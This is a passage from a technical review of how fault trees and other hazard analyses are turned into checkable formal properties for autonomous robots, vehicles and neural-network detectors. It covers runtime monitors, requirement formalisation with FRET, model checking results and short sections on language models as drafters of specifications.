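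Cardoso and colleagues measured almost no overhead from the monitors on a four-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the overhead stayed roughly constant as they increased the number of waypoints. They expect the same for larger systems because the monitors only observe and do not interfere.

### From detection to enforcement

The rover's monitors run on ROSMonitoring, a framework that generates monitor nodes from a configuration file. The nodes pass events to a separate program, the oracle, which evaluates the property. Engineers can replace the oracle to use a different logic. A monitor can also filter out messages that would violate the property.

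A monitor can reliably check properties that depend on order, such as those from a sequential AND gate, only if messages reach it in the right order. ROS normally preserves the order within a topic, but messages on different topics can arrive out of order. In *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024) tested this on the battery supervisor of a fire-fighting drone. The supervisor's status reports often reached the monitor before the battery readings they were based on, causing frequent wrong verdicts in every run. When the monitor sorted the messages by publication time, all verdicts were correct.

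Sorting causes delays, however. The monitor releases the oldest message only when it holds at least one message from every channel. In the experiment, one channel carried infrequent requests to change the drone's warning lights, so other messages piled up until the battery had fallen to 40%. The system can even deadlock if one channel has to wait for another. The researchers recommend sorting for safety-critical systems in which time is not the top priority. This rules out the rover's radiation alarm, which would be useless if it had to wait for an unrelated message.

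The 2024 version also covers services, in which one node sends a request and waits for a reply. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) adds support for ROS 2 actions, which are longer tasks such as driving to a destination. The monitor follows each task from request to result, and it can refuse a new task or cancel one under way. It replies to a forbidden request with a refusal, because dropping the request would leave the sender waiting.

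They tested this on a simulated mobile base with an arm and a gripper. Separate software packages control the driving and the arm, and neither one knows what the other is doing. The monitor enforces three rules:

G (drive request ⇒ arm stowed ∨ arm in carrying position)  
G (arm request ⇒ ¬driving)  
G (gripper-opening request ⇒ ¬driving)

In one run without the monitor, the arm unfolded during a five-metre drive, and in another the gripper dropped a box while the robot was driving. When the monitor was active, both requests were refused and the robot continued to its destination.

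The last two rules have the same form as the delivery robot's G ¬(O ∧ V), but they were written by hand. A fault tree would probably have revealed a gap in them. If the top event is "the arm unfolds while the robot drives", its AND gate has two inputs, arm movement and driving, and either can start first. The rules cover only the case where driving starts first. Suppose the arm has just accepted a request to unfold, and a drive request arrives while its joints are still in the stowed position. All three rules hold, but the arm unfolds while the robot drives. The condition G ¬(arm moving ∧ driving) rules out both orders, although the monitor would also have to track the arm's tasks.

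A monitor that enforces properties takes more time than one that only listens, because each message has to wait for a verdict. Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured this delay with very short calculation tasks in 7,600 settings. In the median setting, the run took 6.52 times as long with the monitor as without it. The monitor typically added 5 to 17 milliseconds per task, which is negligible for a one-minute drive but not for a robot that performs many brief actions. The oracle in this test approved everything without evaluating a formula, so checking a real property could add to the delay.

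After a high reading, a monitor of this kind could block every destination for the nuclear rover except the entrance, though it could not make a stationary rover leave. Blocking and cancelling tasks can enforce a prohibition, but enforcing an obligation requires a recovery program that issues its own commands, which Cardoso and colleagues left to future work.

### Comparing designs for automated cars

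A runtime monitor needs something that runs, but engineers have to choose a car's hardware long before that. Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2017), in *Model-Based Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems*, a collaboration between BMW and RWTH Aachen University, used fault trees to compare designs for the guidance system of an automated car. The system perceives the surroundings, plans a path and controls the actuators, such as the brakes. The top event is that the car follows an unsafe path. Since the driver may not be paying attention, the system has to keep working for a while after a part has failed. The study considers three ways to achieve this:

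- Triple redundancy: three identical channels run in parallel, and a voter overrules one that disagrees with the others.
- Safety channel: a simpler channel runs alongside the normal one and takes over if the normal channel's plan is unsafe.
- Fallback channel: the main channel detects its own hardware faults, and a switch then activates a channel that has been on standby.

AND and OR gates cannot describe these designs accurately because they ignore the order in which parts fail. If the switch breaks after it has activated the fallback channel, it has no effect, but if it breaks before then, the car is stuck with a failed main channel. Dynamic fault trees add gates for the order of failures, and for spare parts that wear more slowly or not at all until they are in use.

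The researchers drew the upper part of each tree by hand, showing how failures of individual functions lead to an unsafe path. A program then attached the hardware fault trees based on which processor runs each function. Engineers can therefore move a function to another processor without redrawing the tree.

The model checker Storm converts the complete tree into a Markov chain, a state machine in which each transition has a rate. It then calculates measures such as the probability that the top event occurs within 10,000 hours of operation. The derived property is thus a limit on a probability, where the earlier safety conditions were absolute prohibitions. Four of the eight scenarios show the effect of the design:

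| Design | Main processors | Elements in the tree | States | Failure within 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy | 3 | 233 | 5,377 | 1.58% |
| Safety channel | 3 | 211 | 5,953 | 1.02% |
| Safety channel | 1 | 185 | 193 | 5.99% |
| Fallback channel | 2 | 170 | 385 | 1.02% |

Running both channels on a single processor makes failure almost six times as likely, because one hardware fault can disable both. The two best designs are equally likely to fail within 10,000 hours, but the mean time to failure is about 342,000 hours with the safety channel and 285,000 hours with the fallback channel.

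The analysis also showed that, with the safety channel on three processors, about 98% of failures within 10,000 hours happen without the car first switching to that channel. Limiting how long the car may drive on its safety channel would therefore prevent very few failures.

The largest tree had 305 elements and almost four million states. Building its state space took about ten and a half minutes, and calculating two of the measures exceeded the one-hour limit. Storm could calculate the failure probability to within 3% in 22 seconds by exploring only 324,990 states.

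*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the study, emphasises that these calculations give hard guarantees, whereas simulation gives only statistical confidence. The guarantees hold for the tree and the failure rates the engineer enters. The rates used here are illustrative and do not describe any BMW system, so the comparison between designs is more informative than the percentages.

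Ghadhab and colleagues also assume that functions such as perception contain no systematic faults. If the perception software fails to detect a pedestrian while all the hardware is working, the tree shows no failure. These trees have no equivalent of the delivery robot's event M, so the 1.02% does not account for one.

### Updating a fault tree in flight

The car study uses fixed failure rates, whereas *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022) updates the probabilities in a drone's fault tree during flight. The paper presents a general tree with 28 basic events but explains the method with a smaller one that covers the battery, processor and propulsion system. Each basic event in the smaller tree contains its own small model, which receives sensor data.

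The battery model is a Markov process with four charge levels, and the propulsion model depends on which motors are working. The processor model uses the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat accelerates ageing:

expected life = reference life / exp[(E/k) × (1/T₀ − 1/T)]

T is the current temperature and T₀ the reference temperature, both in kelvins. E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly temperature affects expected life, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The study uses a reference life of 1,000 hours at 29 °C and an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts. At 60 °C, the expected life drops to about 340 hours.

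The researchers tested the method on a four-rotor drone that inspects power lines from a height of about 50 metres. The software recalculated the probability of failure every second and triggered an emergency landing if it exceeded 0.9. In a normal mission of 750 seconds, the probability stayed below this threshold. They then simulated a sudden drop in battery charge from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds and an overheating processor from 400 seconds. The estimated probability passed the threshold at 500 seconds, which triggered the landing.

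These figures are hard to take literally as probabilities. A threshold of 0.9 would allow the drone to keep flying with an 89% chance of failure, and the drone flew for more than four minutes after losing half of its remaining charge. The estimate also jumps during a normal flight when the charge falls below 75%, only because the battery model moves to its next level. Aslansefat and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to safety experts and assume that the monitoring is perfect.

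The rover's monitor can report a fault only after the whole pattern has occurred. The drone's probability estimate rises as the parts deteriorate, so it can prompt a landing while the drone is still under control. However, the estimate is harder to check, because it takes many flights to show that a probability was wrong, whereas a single flight can show that a formula was violated.

### State machines for automated driving

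The state-machine translation by Selvaraj and colleagues came from work on automated driving at Chalmers University of Technology and Zenuity. It gives each gate its own small state machine. For an OR gate, any input takes the machine from its initial state to a failure state. For an AND gate, the machine has a separate path for every order in which the inputs can occur. Conditions link the machines so that one higher up the tree can use an intermediate event only after the machine below has reached its failure state.

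The tool Supremica tests whether certain faults are sufficient for the accident by blocking all other basic events and checking whether the combined machine can still always reach the top event. The shortest paths to the top event give the minimal cut sets. The pressure tank has five: the tank itself, the relay K2, and the pressure switch together with any one of three other parts.

Unlike the LTL formula for the AND gate, this translation lists every order in which the inputs can occur. A gate with ten inputs therefore needs 3,628,800 paths, although a machine that tracked only which inputs had occurred would need 1,024 states. Listing every order makes a priority-AND gate easy to represent, because the engineer keeps the one path with the right order and deletes the rest.

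Selvaraj and colleagues integrated the method into a systems engineering tool common in the car industry, but their published example is still the tank from the handbook. They suggest adding a model of the system's normal behaviour and using the fault tree to produce formal specifications for it. Supervisory control theory provides methods for computing a controller that keeps a system within a specification. If this worked for a vehicle, the fault tree would help produce safe software as well as check it.

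### A submarine without a fault tree

In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (2011), Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues verified a detailed model of the autonomous submarine Autosub6000 without starting from a fault tree. The submarine surveys the deep sea floor and has travelled 30 kilometres under an Antarctic ice shelf, out of contact with its ship and with no hope of rescue. The researchers converted a 15,000-line engineering model into 27 communicating processes. In consultation with the submarine's engineers, they then injected 13 faults into the model and wrote 85 specifications.

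The model checker MCMAS needed just under two hours to check all the specifications, on a model with about 47 billion reachable states. One of them concerns a low battery:

AG (battery low ∧ ¬"vehicle looks faulty" ⇒ AF "mission terminated")

The submarine satisfies this formula. Other specifications describe what a component "knows", meaning what is true in every state consistent with what the component can observe. When the submarine terminates its mission in this way, the mission controller knows that the battery is low or that one of four obstacle-avoidance failures has occurred, but it does not know which of these happened. A logic of knowledge can determine what a controller can infer from other signals. Torrini and colleagues left such inferences out, so using this logic could make some of their derived rules less strict.

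The five specifications printed in the paper all hold. It is unclear whether the 85 specifications together cover the ways the submarine could be lost, because they are not linked to a common accident. A fault tree would have shown why each specification was needed and which branches had no specification.

A fault tree might also have changed the properties. An analyst who started from "the submarine never returns from under the ice" would soon reach the event "the battery runs out before the submarine gets to open water". The low-battery formula does not exclude this event, because it has no deadline and requires only that the mission end, not that enough charge remain for the way out. The derived property would have to relate the remaining charge to the distance from open water.

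Ezekiel and colleagues mention that their software can generate fault trees from injected faults, much as FSAP does, but they leave this for future work on the submarine. Such a tree would show which of the 8,192 combinations of the 13 injected faults lead to a given failure, but it would not include any fault that had not been injected.

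## Practical obstacles between a hazard analysis and a checkable property

The errors in the nuclear rover's properties arose during the manual steps, before any tool had a formula to work on. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent measurement of what such steps involve, using a robot that helps people dress. The robot finds a garment, prepares it, approaches the user and guides the user's arm into it, so it works within touching distance of someone who may move at any time.

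The hazards in this study came from an earlier safety review, not a fault tree. The reviewers listed the human errors that could occur at each stage of dressing. For the robot's behaviour, they used five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. An analyst applies each word to each step and considers, for example, what happens if the robot lets go of a sleeve too early or never lets go. A later study turned the results into 146 requirements in English, which Chakraborty and colleagues then formalised.

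The study shows how much work remains after someone has written down what must not go wrong. A team with a fault tree faces the same work, because the tree's leaf events are also written in English. The study involved no gates, so it cannot show how well a tree's logic translates into checkable properties.

### From sentences to formulas

The researchers used FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. The writer fills in separate fields for the trigger, the responsible component, the timing and the required response, and FRET generates a temporal logic formula. One of the finished requirements reads:

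Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

The work took ten weeks. Two researchers wrote the 146 requirements, and two experts, one on the dressing robot and one on FRET, checked every one. Discussing unclear requirements with the dressing expert took about ten hours, or about four minutes per requirement, which is manageable for a team that can consult someone who has run the experiments. Nobody recorded how many formulas changed as a result, so we can't tell how many mistakes would have remained without such an expert.

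The 146 requirements became 117 different formal ones, because the researchers split some and merged others. Requirement S17 shows both. It concerns a user who gets in the robot's way, and it recommended tracking the user's position, alerting the user at a defined boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop. A formula needs either "and" or "or", and the choice decides whether a robot with an alarm but no emergency stop is acceptable. The researchers wrote three requirements:

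- S17_a: if a collision is possible, pause the movement and remind the user to keep still.
- S17_b: track the user and give an alert if they leave the robot's operating range.
- S17_c: make an emergency stop if there is a risk of collision.

All three apply, so the split settled the question in favour of "and".

S17_a turned out to have the same formal version as S11, a requirement from another stage of the task. S11 came from a recommendation that the robot pause if the user moves nearby. The shared version applies when the robot has detected a potential collision, and it adds the reminder. It is therefore weaker than the original recommendation unless the software treats every nearby movement as a potential collision. The researchers kept both records so that an engineer who later changes the formula can see that it addresses two hazards.

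Merging requirements can also lose one of them. One requirement was that the robot listen for speech while it plays audio, and another was that it stop the audio when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, which requires the audio to stop once the robot detects speech. A robot with its microphone switched off satisfies this formula because it never detects speech. S17_a has the same weakness, since a robot that detects no collisions never has to pause. A missed detection therefore needs its own requirement, as M does in the delivery robot's tree.

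### Thresholds and timing words

The dressing robot's detection requirement originally called for "a high level of accuracy". In the formal version, the robot must detect a potential collision with a probability of at least 0.9. A "timely" corrective action became one within 30 seconds, and another "timely" response became one within five time steps. The dressing expert chose these values based on experience with laboratory experiments.

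Experience is a reasonable starting point for these numbers, but they also need a safety argument, which the study does not provide. A detector that just meets the requirement misses one potential collision in ten, so if its misses are independent, it has about a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten potential collisions. Whether 30 seconds is soon enough depends on what the arm does in the meantime. Even at 5 centimetres per second, it could travel 1.5 metres. By contrast, the delivery robot's limit of 0.3 seconds followed from its speed and braking distance.

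FRETISH also makes the writer choose a timing word, and "immediately" and "before" account for 82 of the 117 requirements. Both words have exact meanings that are easy to overlook. With L for "tracking is lost", S for "motion has stopped" and X for "in the next state", the requirement about lost tracking becomes

G ((¬L ∧ X L) ⇒ X S) ∧ (L ⇒ S)

The first part covers tracking that fails during the run, and the second covers tracking that is already lost at the start. "Immediately" means in the same time step. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this refers to the formula's logical steps and does not establish that the physical arm stops without delay.

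The word "upon" leaves a more serious gap because it limits the rule to the moment when tracking fails. The arm may start moving again one step later, while the robot still cannot locate the user. Replacing "upon" with "whenever" would close this gap, because it gives G (L ⇒ S).

The word "before" produces a formula much like the weak-until rule for the delivery robot's self-test, with the same limitation. For example, one requirement allows a dressing robot to report that dressing is complete only after it has dressed the user correctly. After the first success, the formula would still hold if the robot reported the next garment as complete when it was inside out.

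### Checking requirements for conflicts

FRET can test whether a set of requirements is realisable, meaning that some program could satisfy all of them whatever inputs it receives. The check needs no model of the robot. FRET divides the requirements into groups of connected requirements and passes each group to the model checker Kind2.

In the dressing study, the check exposed a conflict between two rules about spoken commands:

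- If a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot must immediately confirm it.
- If a command is incomplete, the robot must use more than one kind of input before confirming it.

Each rule is sensible, but the first and second conflict when a command is both ambiguous and incomplete. The first requires confirmation in the current step, while the second forbids it until the robot has used another kind of input. A similar rule about background noise conflicts with the first in the same way.

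The researchers proposed changing the first rule so that the robot must use several kinds of input before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. This removes the clash but also the obligation to confirm, because a robot that never confirms anything satisfies the new rule. Related requirements about validating commands may still impose that obligation. The researchers repeated the check with the changed rule but do not report the outcome.

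Most of the other failures concerned the robot's initial state. Four groups of safety requirements were unrealisable because they could be violated in that state, and three other categories had the same problem. Unless an engineer specifies how the robot starts, the checker has to include cases where the robot switches on with tracking already lost and a garment halfway up someone's arm. Adding assumptions about the initial state fixes this, but someone then has to make sure that they hold in practice.

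Kind2 timed out on two groups of safety requirements, crashed on a third, and timed out several more times elsewhere, so those groups got no answer. The researchers also checked each of the six categories of requirement separately, so they could have missed a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement.

The check also ignores probabilities, which appear in ten of the 117 requirements, and treats "with probability at least 0.9" as "always". Replacing a lower limit in this way can create a false conflict but cannot hide a real one, because a program that always responds correctly also does so at least 90% of the time. However, the hypothetical program that satisfies the requirements may include a perfect collision detector, which no real camera can provide. Requirements can therefore pass the realisability check even if nobody can build the robot.

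Conflicts are less of a problem for the safety conditions derived earlier from fault trees. A set of rules that only forbids actions is always realisable, because a robot that does nothing obeys them all. Conflicts arise when the rules also include obligations, such as confirming a command or delivering a parcel. A real specification needs both prohibitions and obligations, so a team with a fault tree would meet this problem as soon as it added requirements for the robot's tasks to the derived properties.

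Properties derived from fault trees also need thresholds, exact timing and assumptions about the start. Fault trees would not necessarily lead to the same reduction from 146 requirements to 117, because that depended on how the original list was written. A cause that appears in several branches of a fault tree should have one name, which avoids some duplicates, and the analyst would have had to turn "and/or" into a gate. The study covers only the requirements, and nobody has yet tested the 117 formal versions against the dressing robot or a model of it.

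### Moving requirements between tools

*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes an inspection rover that did get as far as verification. The rover drives across a grid map, looks for places hotter than expected and recharges when its battery is low. The engineers did a hazard analysis on a model of its architecture, derived 28 requirements and wrote them all in FRETISH.

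FRETISH cannot express "for all", so it cannot directly state that every cell on a planner's route must be free of obstacles. In seven of the 28 requirements, the engineers used auxiliary variables as placeholders, then added the missing quantifiers by hand after FRET had generated its output. An error in this manual step would not appear in the FRETISH version, the version other engineers are most likely to read.

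Kind2 could not verify some properties of the planner, so the engineers built a second model in Event-B, a method based on set theory and theorem proving. FRET cannot translate into Event-B, so they translated the requirements by hand as well. Event-B suited the task of checking that the rover's routes were obstacle-free, but it has no built-in notion of time, so a stopping deadline would have required an explicit clock in the model.

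Another obstacle is that FRET interprets an empty timing field as "eventually". Of the rover's requirements, 13 have this timing, either by choice or by default, as do 17 of the 20 for a robotic arm that catches spent rocket stages. As with F ¬V, a runtime monitor can never report a breach of such a requirement, so leaving the field empty for a hazard is close to having no requirement.

Farrell and colleagues also show that formalising a list of requirements can make it longer. For an aircraft engine controller, 14 requirements in English grew to 42 after the team discussed them with the manufacturer and studied 20 test cases. According to the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), some requirements for the rocket-stage arm seemed satisfactory in simulation but did not fit the physical arm's limitations.

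### Deriving properties from failure propagation

Deriving properties from a model of how failures spread can also reduce manual work. Hassanpour (2022), in *Using Safety Analysis Techniques to Derive Safety Properties for Formal Verification*, starts from rules that engineers write for each component. Each rule maps a failure at the component's input to the resulting failure at its output, using failure types much like the guide words in the dressing study. A tool can combine these rules to predict how a failure spreads through the whole system.

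For example, when a train is about to leave, its door controller receives a departure signal and sends a signal to lock the door. The corresponding rule is that if the departure signal is missing, the lock signal will be missing too. Hassanpour turns this rule into a contract: if the departure signal is not missing, the lock signal is not missing either.

With p for the input failure and q for the output failure, the rule is p ⇒ q and the contract is ¬p ⇒ ¬q. The contract does not follow from the rule, because the lock signal could go missing for another reason, such as a bug in the controller. In the terms used for gates, the rule expresses correctness and the contract expresses completeness. Using the contract is still legitimate, because a model checker tests it instead of assuming it.

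The formula for the model checker should therefore be ¬(¬p ∧ q), which forbids an output failure without an input failure. For a missing signal, the failure consists in the signal being off. The door controller's contract thus becomes

¬(departure ∧ ¬lock)

The published assertion is instead

¬(¬departure ∧ lock)

This formula forbids locking the door without a departure signal, but it allows the train to receive a departure signal while the door stays unlocked, which is the failure the contract was meant to exclude. The assertion passed model checking, but it could not have failed, because the published model never changes the controller's lock variable from its initial value of "off". The correct formula would have failed and revealed this omission.

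The derived properties are also narrow. Hassanpour derived four for the train door and four for a pair of traffic lights, each about the signals of a single component. The properties closest to an accident, such as the rule that a train must not leave with its door open, came from specification documents. Hassanpour acknowledges that the derived properties are not necessarily the most interesting ones, which would relate several components. A fault tree has an advantage here because it connects every derived property to the accident at its root.

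Even accident-level properties need to be written carefully. In the traffic-light example, the published assertions are meant to check that the two lights are never green together, but they compare only the lights' initial colours.

### Accidents in which no part fails

A more fundamental objection, from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), is that fault trees identify the wrong kind of cause. STPA examines the commands and feedback that pass between the parts of a system. The STPA handbook, as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), states that accidents can also result from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and cannot be established from component reliability alone.

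Defenders of fault trees can reply that a gate can combine normal events with failures, as in the delivery robot's combination {P, O, V}. The objection therefore applies to analysts who list only broken parts, not to the notation.

However, a notation that can express a combination does not help anyone to think of it. STPA gives the analyst a more systematic way to search. For every command in the system, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists. Applied to the delivery robot's command to switch off the drive, they give the following results:

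| How the command could be unsafe | Example | In the robot's fault tree? |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not give it | The robot drives on although the flag is up. | Yes |
| The program gives it and this causes harm | The robot stops suddenly and a porter close behind falls over it. | No |
| The timing or order is wrong | The drive goes off after the 0.3-second deadline. | No |
| The duration is wrong | The drive comes back on before the flag has cleared. | No |

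The tree contains only the first case. The second would need its own tree, because this tree's top event is the robot striking a person. The third and fourth became properties only after a closer look at order and timing. Asking four simple questions about one command would have identified all four cases at the start.

Feedback is harder to fit into a tree. Suppose a visitor steps aside to let the robot pass, the robot steers the same way, and both keep correcting until they collide. Each movement is a reaction to the previous one, so the causes form a loop, but deriving safety conditions depends on no event in the tree being its own cause. An analyst can treat each round of corrections as a separate event, but then has to decide in advance how many rounds to include.

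STPA also requires formalisation. Analysts derive its safety constraints by negating the hazards, so "the robot strikes a person" becomes "the robot must not strike a person", which is the property G ¬H. Its more detailed results describe commands that are unsafe in a particular context, and an engineer has to translate that context into variables, thresholds and deadlines. STPA and fault trees work well together because STPA's four questions help an analyst find the events and the tree's gates record how they combine.

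### Language models as drafters

Language models could help with this work, since much of it consists of turning English into structured text, but there is little direct evidence on how well they draw fault trees. *JFTA-Bench* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) contains 126 trees, averaging 140 nodes, that cover failures in 24 fields such as energy and aerospace. Human experts wrote only three of the trees, and they reviewed the rest after language models drafted them from an expert's example. Models can therefore produce drafts of a useful size, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many corrections the reviewers made or whether they looked for missing causes.

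In the benchmark, a model receives a finished tree and has to find the faults by questioning a simulated user, who gives vague answers and sometimes corrects an earlier one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all the faults in 53.76% of cases. Its score fell from 70% with one or two faults to 41% with five or more. Most of the models' errors were planning failures, such as repeating a question the user had already answered. These scores reflect how well the models manage a long conversation and are weak evidence about how well they can draw a tree.

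*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested the translation of English into temporal logic on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o translated 49 correctly (43.8%). It identified 98.5% of the basic statements in the requirements, so most of its errors came from combining them incorrectly.

Ma and colleagues therefore divided the task in their system, Req2LTL. The language model breaks a requirement down into a tree of conditions and time limits, and a conventional program turns the tree into a formula by fixed rules. This raised the score to 88.4%, compared with 65.2% when the model wrote the formula without the intermediate tree. The result supports deriving properties from fault trees, where fixed rules also combine the parts.

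The 13 remaining errors came from ambiguous requirements. One called for an aircraft to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible", which the model translated as "eventually". The reference answer, "in the next step", is also an interpretation, like the 30 seconds in the dressing study. Better translation cannot supply a number that the requirement leaves out. Engineers corrected all 13 formulas within ten minutes by editing a diagram of the intermediate tree.

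More recently, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six newer models without such a system, giving each model 15 requirements five times. GPT-5.2 did best, with 83% of its first attempts correct on average. Given five attempts, four of the models produced at least one correct formula for 93% of the requirements, but someone then has to identify the correct one.

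Even short requirements could be difficult. One allowed manual override except under two special conditions, and only 17% of the translations were correct. The typical error was an implication that pointed the wrong way. For the delivery robot, a comparable rule would be "driving is allowed except while the flag is up". The correct formula and the typical mistake are:

G (O ⇒ ¬V)  
G (¬O ⇒ V)

The second formula requires the robot to drive whenever the flag is down and places no restriction on it when the flag is up. A robot that drives into a person while the flag is up can therefore satisfy this plausible-looking formula. Newcomb and Ochoa found 23 formulas that could be true even when the system violated the requirement. Such errors are more dangerous than syntax errors, which a tool would reject.

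The language models in these tests are no longer the strongest available, so the percentages probably understate what is possible now. The types of error are still a useful guide to what a reviewer should check. Using the same language model to draft the tree, the system model and the formulas is risky, because it may leave the same cause out of all three, and the tree then can't reveal the gap in the system model.

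### What cheaper proofs change

AI systems now write very large computer-checked proofs, which makes the last step of verification much easier. Farrell and colleagues describe a 2022 contest in which teams had to verify a program that thins out the three-dimensional scans used by the rocket-stage arm. The best teams completed two of the five tasks. Some could state the remaining properties but could not prove them. An AI system that writes proofs removes the main obstacle for properties like these. It could also help with the rover's planner, which Kind2 could not handle.

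A computer-checked proof shows that a formula follows from a model and a set of assumptions. The proof checker verifies every step, but it cannot determine whether the formula excludes the intended hazard. It would accept a proof of the reversed train-door assertion, because the proof would be valid. It would also accept a proof that the dressing robot stops when it loses track of the user, even if the arm moves again one step later.

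Proofs that take little effort can still help engineers test a specification. An engineer can describe a run that is clearly dangerous and have an AI system try to prove that the formula forbids it. For the dressing robot, testing a run in which the arm restarts while tracking is still lost would reveal the problem with "upon". The engineer can also check whether an assertion can fail, or whether the derived properties and assumptions together imply G ¬H. When proofs took more effort, few teams could do these checks on top of the main verification.

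These checks require people who can describe the dangerous runs and state the accident in terms of the model's variables. They also require measurements. For example, whether 30 seconds is soon enough for someone whose arm is caught in a sleeve depends on how hard the robot pulls and how much force the person can bear.

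## Neural networks as causes in a fault tree

The delivery robot's branch {P, M} still depends on the condition that the detector raises the flag whenever a person is in the robot's path. Leaving out the detector's processing time, this is

G (P ⇒ O)

Unlike O, which is a variable inside the robot, P is a fact about the corridor. A neural network detector receives only an array of brightness values from a camera. To check the formula against the network, an engineer would have to replace P with a condition on those values that holds exactly when the image shows a person in the path. Nobody knows how to write such a condition, which is why engineers train networks for this task.

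Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a requirement that needs refining. The refined requirement has to define which characteristics make something a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian may be, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. Distances and counts can be written in a formula, but a pedestrian's appearance can only be specified through a set of labelled photographs, and the network may still get a new photograph wrong. Burton therefore asks for evidence that the requirement holds with a high enough probability, rather than proof that it holds for all inputs.

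### A probability budget for a sign detector

A fault tree can supply the required probability. Given a limit on how often the top event may occur, the gates determine how often each leaf may occur. The vehicle guidance study assigned such rates to hardware but assumed that perception software had no systematic faults. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) assigns such a rate to a neural network.

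The network is part of an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera films the way ahead while the aircraft taxis, the network detects the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas, and the system alerts the crew. The system can also brake, but Pai's analysis covers only the alert.

Aviation guidelines avoid failure probabilities for software and prescribe a careful development process instead. A trained network is also deterministic, since the same image always produces the same answer. Pai argues that it can still have a failure probability, because all the randomness comes from which images the aircraft encounters, and some images occur more often than others. The probability that the network is wrong about the next image is the sum of the frequencies of all the images it gets wrong.

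The derivation has six steps:

1. A hazard assessment rates a faulty alert as a minor failure, because the pilot is also watching for signs. Such a failure may occur at most once per 1,000 flight hours.
2. The fault tree leads from the faulty alert down to the leaf "failure to confirm a sign". This leaf has a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves it, mainly because an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴.
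3. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the network must detect signs from up to 85 metres away. Together with the braking distance, these figures leave time for 12 images.
4. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
5. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is the sum of C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum reaches the budget at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.
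6. A test has to show that the network meets this requirement. With n independent images, the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than ε with a probability of at most 2exp(−2nε²). Pai wants this probability to be no more than 1 in 1,000 for ε = 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. This takes 26,393 images.

At p = 0.1, the exact formula in the fifth step gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. An earlier assessment of the same braking system used an approximation and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, with 5 detections enough to confirm a sign. Under the exact formula, that detector's failure probability would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget.

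Pai assumes that the camera works, that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign, and that no data are lost or corrupted in transit. The analysis also leaves out false alarms, which makes the threshold of 6 look arbitrary. If only misses mattered, one detection should be enough to confirm a sign, and the failure probability would drop to 10⁻¹². Engineers require more because a system that reacted to every detection would raise too many false alerts. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic and plans to include them.

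The independence assumption is a more serious problem. The 12 images show the same sign within about a second, in the same light. Suppose one sign in ten is so faded that the network misses it in every image, and the network detects all the other signs every time. The miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but the system fails to confirm 10% of signs, which is 500 times the budget.

Pai concedes that consecutive images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must test the finished component on realistic sequences. This defence works only if the test includes the original requirement of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for whole sequences, as Pai's list does, because meeting the requirement for single images doesn't guarantee meeting the one for sequences. To demonstrate 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly at 95% confidence, the system would have to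 confirm about 15,000 different signs without a failure.

### How many encounters the delivery robot needs

The same reasoning gives a target for M. Suppose that the robot meets a person who doesn't step aside 0.1 times an hour, and that the designers accept one strike per million hours from this branch. The detector may then miss

10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁵

of these people, or 1 in 100,000. A miss here means that the detector fails throughout the approach, until it is too late to stop. The dressing robot's requirement of 0.9 for detecting potential collisions would allow 10,000 times as many misses.

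If the true miss rate is p, a detector gets through n independent encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the test to rule out rates above 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% when p = 10⁻⁵:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 10⁻⁵) ≈ 300,000

At 0.1 encounters an hour, this takes three million hours. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would need almost three and a half years. A single miss during the test would raise the required number of encounters to about 474,000, and retraining the network would, strictly speaking, restart the count.

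Combining images may not be enough to reach the target, because a detector's errors in successive images are not independent. If they were, a detector that misses a person in 10% of images would miss them in all five of five images only once in 100,000 times. But a network that fails to recognise somebody in a dark coat against a dark wall is likely to fail again in the next four images, which show the same coat and wall.

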